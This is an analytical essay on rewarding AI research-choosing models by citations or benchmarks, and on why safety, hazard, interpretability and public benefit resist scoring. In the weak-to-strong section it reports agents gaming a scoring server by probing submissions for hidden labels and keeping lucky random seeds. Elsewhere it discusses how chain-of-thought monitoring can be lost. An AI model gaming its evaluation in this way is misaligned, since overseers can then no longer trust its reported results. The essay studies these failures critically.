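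Other systems that predict the impact of research have similar targets. *MIRAI* (2026) describes earlier predictors trained on citation counts, or on scores that also account for a paper's position in the citation network. *LLM4Impact* (2026) forecasts citations over five years and also tests a version that adjusts for how much each field cites. The adjustment stops a biology paper from scoring higher than a mathematics paper merely because biologists cite more, but the score still depends only on researchers' citations. *LLM4Impact* also has a demonstration where users can change a paper's authors, institution or venue and see the predicted citations change. A reward based on such a forecast could favour well-known laboratories.

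*SciImpact* (2026) has the broadest target, which includes awards, media attention, and the adoption of published tools and datasets as well as citations. Adoption could capture some societal benefit that citations miss, such as use of the Amharic word list in the earlier example. However, the paper warns that all these signals may favour particular fields and institutions. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that aligns AI-assisted peer review with long-term citations, leaves balancing impact against other goals, such as novelty and rigour, to future work.

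Some evidence supports letting the community set the standard. Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the AI proposals that matched no human paper were good ideas that people had overlooked. In their blind review, those proposals received the lowest ratings. A community's choices therefore carry information about which ideas are sound. But the reviewers were experts in the same areas and may share the community's priorities, so the test is less informative about values that the whole field neglects.

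### Nine agents and one score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) is the most detailed record of AI systems choosing research methods by a measured result. A team of automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the strong model to do better than the weak one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, so progress on the problem would have safety value.

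The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the formula as

PGR = (student − weak teacher) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher)

where the ceiling is the performance of the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 75 has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

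The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. The teacher was a Qwen model with about 0.5 billion parameters and the student one with about 4 billion, small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AARs reached 0.97 within five days. In the example with 60 and 80, the student would score 64.6 with the researchers' PGR and 79.4 with the agents'. The agents worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The comparison is a little uneven, because the agents could invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones and had far more working hours.

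Each agent worked in its own isolated environment but shared findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from these environments. An agent could send its predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, get back a PGR, and then decide what to try next. The PGR wasn't a training signal for Claude, so it is not strictly an outcome reward. But the agents were hill-climbing on it, which puts similar pressure on the choice of method.

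One of their methods, which reached 0.78, uses clues such as the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees to estimate how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It combines each label with the strong model's prediction by Bayes' rule and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then repeats the process twice, using the student's improved predictions. Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail.

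#### Fewer kinds of ideas

Left to themselves, the agents soon settled on the same few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and tracked the variety with Shannon entropy,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of agents working in each family. If nine agents work in nine different families, H is about 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and three on one other family, it is 0.9, and if all nine work on the same thing, it is zero.

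The researchers kept the agents' ideas varied by giving each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. The PGR then rose faster and further. Without these starting points, the agents still reached almost three times the human result, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Variety helped raise the score, but the agents lost that variety when each was free to follow whatever looked promising, and people had to restore it through the instructions. Agents would be even less likely to preserve a value that does nothing for the score.

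#### Methods that didn't carry over

Wen and colleagues then tested two of the methods on mathematics and coding tasks that the agents had not used for hill-climbing, allowing only changes to settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse for code.

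Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting one, which had a PGR of 0.78, so the best-scoring method may not have been tested at that scale. They suspect that their way of eliciting the large model's own preferences, a one-token choice between A and B, was too crude. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

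#### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some of the agents' methods had no safety value. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. People will need weak-to-strong methods for questions they can't check by running a program, so a method that avoids supervision doesn't help them.

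Agents also used the server to obtain correct labels. Each example has only two possible labels, so an agent could submit its predictions twice with one answer changed and see which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. Others trained a method with many random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices), kept the luckiest result and built on it. This is the regressional failure that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, repeated in a loop.

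Wen and colleagues detected these entries, and Anthropic says it disqualified them. None of the researchers had predicted them, although they had prepared the data to resist shortcuts, for instance by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every difficulty level. Limiting submissions helped only when the cap was as tight as about ten over hundreds of hours. The researchers also acknowledge that with unlimited submissions the test set in effect became a validation set, the data researchers use to tune a method. The 0.97 therefore probably overestimates how well the method would do on fresh chat data, and the results on mathematics and coding are better evidence.

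#### Taste, and ideas that nobody can check

Wen and colleagues consider the objection that AI models lack research taste. If taste means only choosing directions that lead to good results, they think it is debatable whether automated research needs taste or just diversity. Anthropic adds that agents running many cheap experiments might find by brute force what a researcher with excellent taste would find by judgment. The bottleneck would then move from having ideas to evaluating them.

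That argument holds only for what the score measures. Running a thousand experiments finds the method with the highest PGR, but if PGR doesn't measure whether a method is understandable or easy to misuse, more experiments give no information about either. Wen and colleagues define taste by results for the sake of argument, which leaves out the parts of taste that concern anything else.

The researchers checked whether the methods became harder to follow as the PGR rose, using program length and Claude's ratings of the code. Complexity rose at first, then stayed nearly flat while the PGR kept rising. The researchers could still understand the ideas, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect hard-to-verify ideas to appear eventually if developers optimise only for outcome rewards, at which point "science is no longer about understanding but merely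 hill-climbing". They suggest also training the agents to be legible.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the problem would train a research-choosing model on outcomes, then have people rate its choices from before and after training for safety value, hazard and societal benefit, without knowing which were which. A limited search found no such experiment. Tong and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, but only of predicted citations. Wen and colleagues did not train on outcomes, so they had no such comparison to make. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026), measured safety, but the agents were trying to improve safety benchmarks.

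No one has run the experiment yet, so the claim that outcome rewards damage unmeasured values depends on theory and indirect evidence. There are three good reasons to think the damage might be small.

### Objection: people still choose the problems

In most systems today, a person decides what the research is for. Anthropic's staff picked weak-to-strong supervision because it matters for safety, and no agent could have switched to a more popular topic. Wen and colleagues hope that handing well-specified problems to AI will free researchers for the vaguer and riskier work that most needs human judgment. Developers of impact predictors also want people to stay in charge. *SciImpact* is meant strictly to support human decisions, and *ReviewGuard* recommends using its system only where a person reviews the output.

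For the agents in this study, the objection is largely right. But the score also influenced the choice of problem. Anthropic says that it deliberately chose a problem with a single objective measure of success, that most alignment problems are not so neat, and that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves much "fuzzier" problems. If agents cost $22 an hour and work only on problems with a clear score, laboratories will have a reason to put more effort into those problems, and capabilities research has more of them. People would still choose the problems, but what the agents can do would put pressure on their choices. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to evaluate the fuzzier tasks too, which would reduce that pressure.

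When a model picks the shortlist, human choice also does less to protect values that the reward leaves out. Suppose 5 of 100 proposals have high safety value, safety value is unrelated to predicted citations, and a funder sees only the ten proposals with the most predicted citations. There is about a 58% chance that the shortlist includes none of the five, and then the funder can't choose one however much they care about safety.

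### Objection: the model keeps its earlier values

Before developers train a commercial model on research outcomes, it has already learned to refuse dangerous requests and to consider people's interests. Algorithms such as GRPO also limit how far each round of training can change it. Such a model might decline to propose a more lethal pathogen even if it predicted many citations for the paper. The AARs had no outcome training, so they kept whatever values Claude had.

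These values did not stop them from extracting hidden labels. That is only weak evidence against the objection, because an agent with unlimited submissions and an instruction to raise a score may not have treated this as cheating. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, by researchers at Anthropic, also provides some evidence against the objection. It found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. The difference came from organising agents into teams, so it doesn't show what outcome training would do.

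There is little evidence on whether good values survive such training. Anthropic says the August 2026 study did not test whether improvements in alignment persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

For a judge model, though, whether its values survive may hardly matter. If the more cited of two papers is the dangerous one, even a judge with excellent values would have to pick it to answer honestly. The harm comes later, when a developer uses the answer as a reward. A model's earlier values can have more effect if it is a generator, because it can decline to write an idea or add a warning to it. But the idea and its warning would then have to survive a tournament against seven other ideas, judged on predicted citations.

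### Objection: safety work often improves capability

Companies have commercial reasons to make models follow instructions reliably, because such models are both safer and more useful. Weak-to-strong supervision also has commercial value. The PGR measures performance, and a method that gets a strong model to learn well from poor labels would help a company that only wanted better products. If enough safety work is like this, rewarding performance would also encourage much of it without a separate term for safety.

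This is a good argument for expecting some safety value to come along with performance, but how much depends on the correlation between them. In the earlier example of picking the best of 100 proposals, a correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.3 would make the winner 2.0 standard deviations safer than average, which is close to the result of picking by safety directly. Nobody appears to have measured the real correlation for AI research, and it probably varies a lot between topics. Even if the average is high, rewarding performance would leave out safety work that makes a system slower or more expensive, such as having a second model check every action, and work that shows a product is unfit for release.

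The reward can also change the form a shared value takes. Efficiency could serve society directly by letting poorer institutions use AI or by reducing energy use. Birhane and colleagues found that 84% of the papers they read valued efficiency, but only 15% of those valued needing few resources. Many authors showed that efficiency allowed larger models or datasets, and none gave evidence that it helped communities with little computing power. Something similar could happen to safety research under a reward for performance. Methods for supervising stronger models would do well if they made those models perform better, but not if they only helped people recognize when to distrust the models.

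## Why are safety, hazard, interpretability and public benefit hard to score?

It is hard to find a score for safety, hazard, interpretability or public benefit that a developer could add to a reward. The score would have to be available soon enough to train on and provide information that citations and benchmark results don't.

Many existing tests score AI systems, but the safety value of a piece of research is the difference it makes. Measuring that difference would require building a system with and without the new method, comparing the two, and estimating how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Hazard and societal benefit are hard to score for the same reason.

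### Safety value

Progress in capability is easy to score because feedback is quick. A researcher trains a model, tests it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast this with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

Alignment researchers want to know whether a model will act against people's intentions once it is in use. They can't safely test this by giving a powerful model the chance to do serious harm. So they rely on indirect evidence from honesty tests, signals inside the model, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can infer from that evidence about the model they care about.

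Bowkis and colleagues call that judgment a fuzzy task because it has no clear criterion for success, unlike a crisp task such as proving a theorem. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. People can tell whether a photo shows a bus, even if they can't say exactly how. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgment of the answers is systematically wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that a substance called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, although they had little evidence for it, until experiments corrected them. In alignment, a wrong but reassuring conclusion could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone noticed the mistake.

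Bowkis and colleagues also list deciding which research directions deserve resources, which is what a research-choosing model does, as a hard-to-supervise task. Developers could train a model for such a task by having it practise on something easier to check. For instance, an AI that will design experiments on honesty could first learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests. This would resemble Mule and colleagues' forecaster, with honesty scores in place of leaderboard scores. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that the training can't be better than the tests. If the tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model learns to predict something else.

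Safety value also depends on what other research exists. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer initially puts the risk at 50%, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the ten papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe become 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and the risk falls to about 0.1%.

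Now suppose that all ten papers assume the same theory of how models behave. After reading them, the developer still sees a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers are worthless. The risk is then

0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 5%,

about fifty times higher. A reward that scored each paper separately would pay as much for the tenth paper as for the first, even though a paper testing the shared theory would be worth much more.

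Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and it applies more to future systems than to current ones. They accept that misaligned behaviour in today's models is often easy to catch, because the models often write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. Some alignment problems can also be scored clearly, as in Anthropic's weak-to-strong study. Still, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, similarly think that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems try to hide misbehaviour.

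#### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

The most convenient proxy for safety is a safety benchmark, which tests models for a property such as honesty or refusal of harmful requests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how much such benchmarks differ from ordinary capability tests. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.

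Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. In every row of the table, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a safe model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judges everyday moral situations correctly | 82% |
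| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 78% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite prompts written to defeat refusal | −31% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoids stereotypes when the text doesn't give the answer | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids ethical violations in text adventure games | −53% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
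| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge that could help someone make a weapon | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise the scores by training a larger model. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. The safety benchmarks include GPQA because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains that come from capability as progress on safety. Because TruthfulQA is one of the benchmarks that tracked capability, adding it to a reward for capability would change few of a model's decisions about what to research.

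The negative correlations are more informative because they identify properties that got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, and note that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a common measure of this. For answers given with the same confidence, it works out as

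Brier score = (accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time but claims to be 80% sure. Its Brier score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Another is right 60% of the time and claims to be 60% sure, so its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The second model's stated confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but it gets the worse score because the second term depends only on accuracy. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 20.1% when they used the first term alone.

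The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two techniques on the same model, since accuracy may then barely change. A reward for research could likewise compare one model with and without the new method. But Ren and colleagues found that researchers often stop controlling for capability. Early work on whether image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for it, and later work moved towards measures that didn't.

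Some real safety properties, such as reliability, rise with capability. Ren and colleagues argue that these properties will probably improve anyway as models grow, so safety researchers should work on problems that growth won't solve. A good score for safety value would therefore subtract the improvement that growth alone would bring.

#### Later tests of the benchmarks

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 newer and older models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for their main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their creators wanted to measure. Two benchmarks for the same concept should rank models in a similar order, and capability benchmarks generally did. Correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias or unsafe-content detection varied widely and were often near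 zero or negative.

Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another. The general findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so Ren and colleagues' concern doesn't apply only to old models. A concept such as bias may cover several distinct things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made.

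A bias benchmark can end up measuring reasoning ability. In one question from the benchmark BBQ, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is also often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

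How a benchmark is scored can also matter more than what it tests. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They found that two benchmarks' both using a language model as the judge predicted their agreement better than their testing the same concept. A safety score in a reward could therefore favour whatever language-model judges rate highly.

Tests of AI agents have similar weaknesses. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where models label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, it was the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well on it by being incompetent.

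R-Judge has a flaw that anyone can check with arithmetic. Its headline measure, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

In R-Judge, 52.7% of cases are unsafe, so a program that labels every case unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models that Wang, Han and colleagues tested scored lower. A model rewarded for choosing research that raises F1 could therefore recommend methods that make an AI label everything unsafe.

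The comparisons between benchmarks are less certain because each model ran only once on each benchmark. Early on, with seven models, there seemed to be a strong trade-off between two of the benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so a reward tuned to the early result would have been fitted to noise.

Narrower scores are more dependable. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and found that the benchmarks measure three separate abilities. It also reports a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests. Models that did well on these two tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusal of harmless requests. Researchers can therefore score refusal consistently, but a reward based on refusal alone would favour methods that also make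 models refuse harmless requests.

### Dual-use hazard

A complete hazard score would estimate how likely someone is to misuse a result and how much more harm they could do with it than without it. Both depend on who obtains the result, what skills and materials they have, and what defences exist. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that find weaknesses in software, which can help a company repair its products or help an attacker break into them. They see it as a key question whether defenders can use such a tool before harmful uses spread. The same result could therefore be more hazardous this year than after everyone has updated their software.

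Serious misuse is also rare, so there are few examples to learn from. If one paper in 10,000 led to serious harm, a developer who traced the consequences of 1,000 papers would have about a 90% chance of finding no harmful case. In 100,000 papers there would be about ten. A model that called every paper harmless would be right 99.99% of the time, so a simple reward for correct predictions would teach it to ignore hazard. The developer could give the harmful cases more weight, but would still have only about ten examples from which to learn what dangerous research has in common.

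The records would also contain errors. Attackers have strong reasons to hide where they got an idea. If an editor or safety team keeps a dangerous result from spreading, the record shows no harm, so a model trained on it would treat similar research as safe.

Researchers can instead test how much dangerous knowledge an AI system has. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) does this for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues found correlations of −81% to −88% between safety on WMDP and capability in the three fields, so more capable models tended to have more of this knowledge. A penalty based on WMDP would therefore apply to almost anything that makes models better in general. WMDP is more useful for comparing two versions of one model, such as before and after researchers try to remove the dangerous knowledge. Because WMDP tests models, it can't score a biology paper.

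Some fields have more direct measures of hazard. Drug-design software, for example, can predict whether a molecule is toxic and lower its score if it is. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how a drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, changed its software to reward toxicity instead of penalising it while preparing a talk on misuse for an arms-control conference. The software produced designs for highly toxic molecules, but nobody made them.

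The exercise shows that a hazard score can help an attacker, and that a more accurate score would help more. A model that reliably ranked research proposals by hazard would also identify the most dangerous ones. Developers can restrict access to such a model, and the scientists involved in the exercise recommended offering models through an interface that the owner controls, with code and data available only on request. But if the score is secret, outside researchers can't easily find its mistakes, and a model trained to choose research might be learning from them.

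Predicted toxicity is also only part of hazard. The software did not account for whether anyone could obtain the materials, make the molecules or use the result, which largely determines how much harm follows. A similar score for AI research would be harder to build because a training method has no single property that corresponds to toxicity.

Human experts might not notice the hazard either. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, but said the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation. They also said that people in their field are not trained to think about misuse, which fits how rarely highly cited machine-learning papers mention harm.

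### Interpretability

A research method can be easy to understand even if the AI system it produces is not. For example, having a model reason in internal numbers instead of words is a simple idea, but people can't read the resulting model's reasoning. Conversely, a complicated training procedure might produce a small model that people can check by hand. Methods and models therefore need separate interpretability scores.

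#### Understandable methods

A good test of a method's interpretability would be whether people who have read its description can predict what it will do in a new situation, or work out why it failed. Testing every proposed method this way would take a lot of skilled people's time. Program length, one of the measures that Wen and colleagues used, takes almost no effort to compute, but a short program can rely on an obscure trick.

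Bowkis and colleagues suggest a test that needs fewer people. An AI would condense a large body of research into a few new pieces of work, and its score would be how well a second AI could predict the original conclusions from those pieces alone. The aim is to give human reviewers less to read, but the second AI could understand a condensed version that baffles a person. Someone would therefore have to repeat the test with human readers from time to time.

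How understandable a method is depends on the reader as well as the text. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who hand their work to AI systems could lose the detailed knowledge they need to find errors. A method would then become harder for them to understand without changing. AI systems could also make research easier to understand, since Chan and colleagues note that these systems leave logs and other records that make their work easier to audit than a person's.

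#### Understandable models

Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks in 2024. Many researchers have since turned to the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a new and fragile opportunity for safety. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute helped write this position paper.

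*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that because models reason in ordinary language, people or other AI systems can read the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. On hard enough tasks, the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so it can't easily leave them out. The paper also explains that developers could lose this readable reasoning by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning or by adopting latent reasoning, in which a model works in internal numbers without writing its steps down.

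Suppose an AI system choosing research compares two model designs, and the one with latent reasoning scores two points higher on a mathematics benchmark. An outcome reward based on that score would favour this design. People would lose a way of checking what the model was doing, and the benchmark doesn't measure that loss.

A reward can also remove written reasoning without any change in design. In the early run of Mule and colleagues' forecaster, answers shrank to nine tokens because explanations earned no reward.

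*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two scores for written reasoning. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the text, and coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The forecaster's nine-token answers would score well on legibility and badly on coverage. After Mule and colleagues penalised short answers, the forecaster gave longer ones that were still legible but only repeated sentences, which adds no coverage. A coverage score could have detected that length had failed as a proxy for reasoning.

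Any capable language model can compute both scores from a prompt, so they are practical to apply to many systems. Their main weakness is that a model could write a clear and complete argument that had little to do with how it reached the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore targets monitorability, roughly whether the text lets someone catch misbehaviour, as a more concrete goal than proving that the text faithfully records the model's reasoning.

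Scores for legibility and coverage are probably better for tracking AI systems than for training them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems for human approval, the remaining errors are the ones reviewers tend to miss. Training on legibility and coverage could similarly teach a model to write whatever the judge finds convincing. A developer could avoid this by using the scores only to compare systems built with and without a new method. But if the scores entered the reward of a model that chooses research, the pressure toward convincing but misleading reasoning would be less direct but would remain, because that model would learn to recommend methods that raise the scores.

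### Societal benefit

A score for societal benefit would have to wait until people outside research felt the effects. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) points out that AI can't speed up biological time. A drug proposed by an AI is only the starting point for testing that can last a decade. Treatments for chronic diseases need years of follow-up, and a crop bred to survive drought has to grow through one or more seasons in different climates.

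Waiting ten years for each label would make the training data out of date. A developer in 2026 who wanted ten years of known consequences would have to use papers from 2016, before researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By contrast, Tong and colleagues could test their judge on 2025 papers less than two years after publication.

The wait before benefits can be measured also differs between fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, but it cannot replace a clinical trial. Tomašev and colleagues expect fields whose results computers can check to advance faster. A reward that counted benefits as soon as they could be measured would draw most of its examples from these fields, and a model trained on it could learn to undervalue medicine and agriculture.

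Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing ideas in stages, first on a computer, then in small studies and finally at full scale. A developer could reward a model for success at the first stage, as a stand-in for later results. However, simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws to earn the reward without achieving the real aim. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want simulations to filter ideas before real experiments, not replace them.

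#### Who gets the credit?

Most useful products depend on many pieces of research, so a score also has to divide the credit among them. The Shapley value is a standard way to do this. It credits each piece with the gain from adding it to the pieces before it, averaged over every possible order.

Suppose a health service for Amharic speakers uses a speech recogniser and the dictionary of positive and negative words from the earlier example. The service is worth 100 with both, 40 with only the recogniser, and nothing with only the dictionary.

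| Order | Gain from the recogniser | Gain from the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser first | 40 | 60 |
| Dictionary first | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

Tomašev and colleagues discuss methods of this kind for pricing datasets that AI systems train on. A developer can estimate what a dataset adds by training a model with and without it, although this takes a lot of computing power. The developer can't measure a paper's benefit to society this way, because nobody can rerun history without the paper. Ten contributions have 1,024 possible combinations, and the developer would have to guess the value of nearly all of them.

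#### One number for different kinds of good

Even if we knew a project's effects and how much credit it deserved for them, someone would have to put very different benefits on one scale. Tomašev and colleagues note that not all scientific outcomes are comparable or reducible to economic value. Whoever sets the score would have to decide how many farmers with a better harvest equal one patient with a longer life, and more data won't settle disagreements about that. They would also have to consider who benefits, because a treatment that helps the average patient can fail in a group that few trials include, and an average would hide this.

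Revenue is one available proxy for public benefit because it reflects what people will pay, but it gives little weight to people with little money and none to free products, such as a dictionary that anyone can download. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind of gap, and say that markets for AI research may need deliberate design to ensure that research for the public good gets funded.

Citations have a different bias because they record use by other researchers. Developers could test how well citations track wider benefit by checking whether highly cited older papers more often led to patents, medical guidelines or new laws. But each of these records covers only one kind of use, and the Amharic dictionary might not appear in any of them.

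## Does adding more objectives to the reward solve the problem?

If developers had a usable score for each of the four missing values, they could add those scores to the reward alongside citations or benchmark gains. This would make it a multi-objective reward, which combines several scores into one number. How much this helps depends on how the scores are combined and how accurate each one is.

### Three rules and three programmes

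Take a proposal with n scores, s₁ to sₙ, none of them below zero. A developer can combine them in several ways, including these:

weighted sum = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

minimum = the smallest of s₁, s₂, …, sₙ

The weights, w₁ to wₙ, are positive numbers that add up to 1.

When no option is best on every objective, the sensible candidates form the Pareto front. An option is on the front if no other available option scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one.

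Suppose a laboratory can fund one of three programmes. In the table, w is the weight on capability and 1 − w is the weight on safety.

| Programme | Capability | Safety | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Safety only | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 | 0 |

All three programmes are on the Pareto front. The balanced one has the highest geometric mean and the highest minimum, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. For it to win, the weighted sums of the other two, 10w and 10(1 − w), would both have to be below 4, so w would have to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. Changing the weights only switches the winner from one extreme programme to the other.

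On a graph of capability against safety, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10), which passes through (5, 5). No set of weights leads to options where the front curves inwards like this. Weights work well where it curves outwards. In the earlier laboratory example, equal weights on all four scores would lead to the best possible result, 5 on each. Developers seldom know the shape of the front in advance.

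The weighted sum would be easier to defend if the laboratory could split its money between the two extreme programmes and get half the results of each, because the resulting (5, 5) is better than the balanced programme on both counts. But research often needs a minimum number of people or processors, so each programme may produce much less than half its results on half the money.

The rules also allow different trade-offs. With a weighted sum, the exchange rate between scores is fixed. If the weights are equal, one more point of capability always makes up for one lost point of safety, even the last one. With a geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, so (8, 2) is as good as (4, 4), and a zero on any score makes the whole result zero. With a minimum, a high score on one objective can't make up for a low score on another, so raising safety from 4 to 10 earns nothing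 while capability stays at 4.

Anthropic has used a geometric mean with its research agents. If a geometric mean were the reward for proposals, a study of how often chatbots deceive their users could score zero, however valuable it was, because it might not raise any capability score.

### Weights depend on units

A weight determines how much capability a laboratory should give up for a point of safety. Choosing a weight is a value judgment, and the number can't be interpreted without knowing the units of each score.

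Suppose proposal A scores 6 out of 10 for capability and 3 out of 10 for safety, while proposal B scores 4 and 6. If each score has a weight of 1, B wins by 10 points to 9. If someone reports capability out of 100 instead and leaves the weights alone, A wins by 63 to 46. Safety now has a tenth of its earlier influence relative to capability, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much it matters.

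With the geometric mean, multiplying one scale by a constant doesn't change the ranking. B wins by 4.9 to 4.2 on the original scales and by 15.5 to 13.4 with capability scored out of 100. But the ranking does depend on where each scale's zero is. If the safety scale ran from 10 to 20 instead of from 0 to 10, A would win by 8.8 to 8.0.

Rescaling the scores first, as Mule and colleagues did with their leaderboards, moves the judgment about how much each objective counts into the choice of scale. If the worst entry gets 0 and the best gets 1, a single terrible entry pushes all the others close to 1, so a given improvement earns less.

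Developers can at least choose a weight by deciding which outcomes should rank higher. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for AI agents that search for information. The main score measures how closely the final answer matches the correct one, and the second measures the agent's progress in finding the right documents. Both run from 0 to 1, and the second has a weight of 0.25, so a perfect answer always beats a completely wrong one, however well each agent searched. But a worse answer can still get a higher total. An answer that scores 0.2 after a perfect search gets 0.45, which beats the 0.4 total for an answer that scores 0.4 after a useless search.

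### Can one number express several aims?

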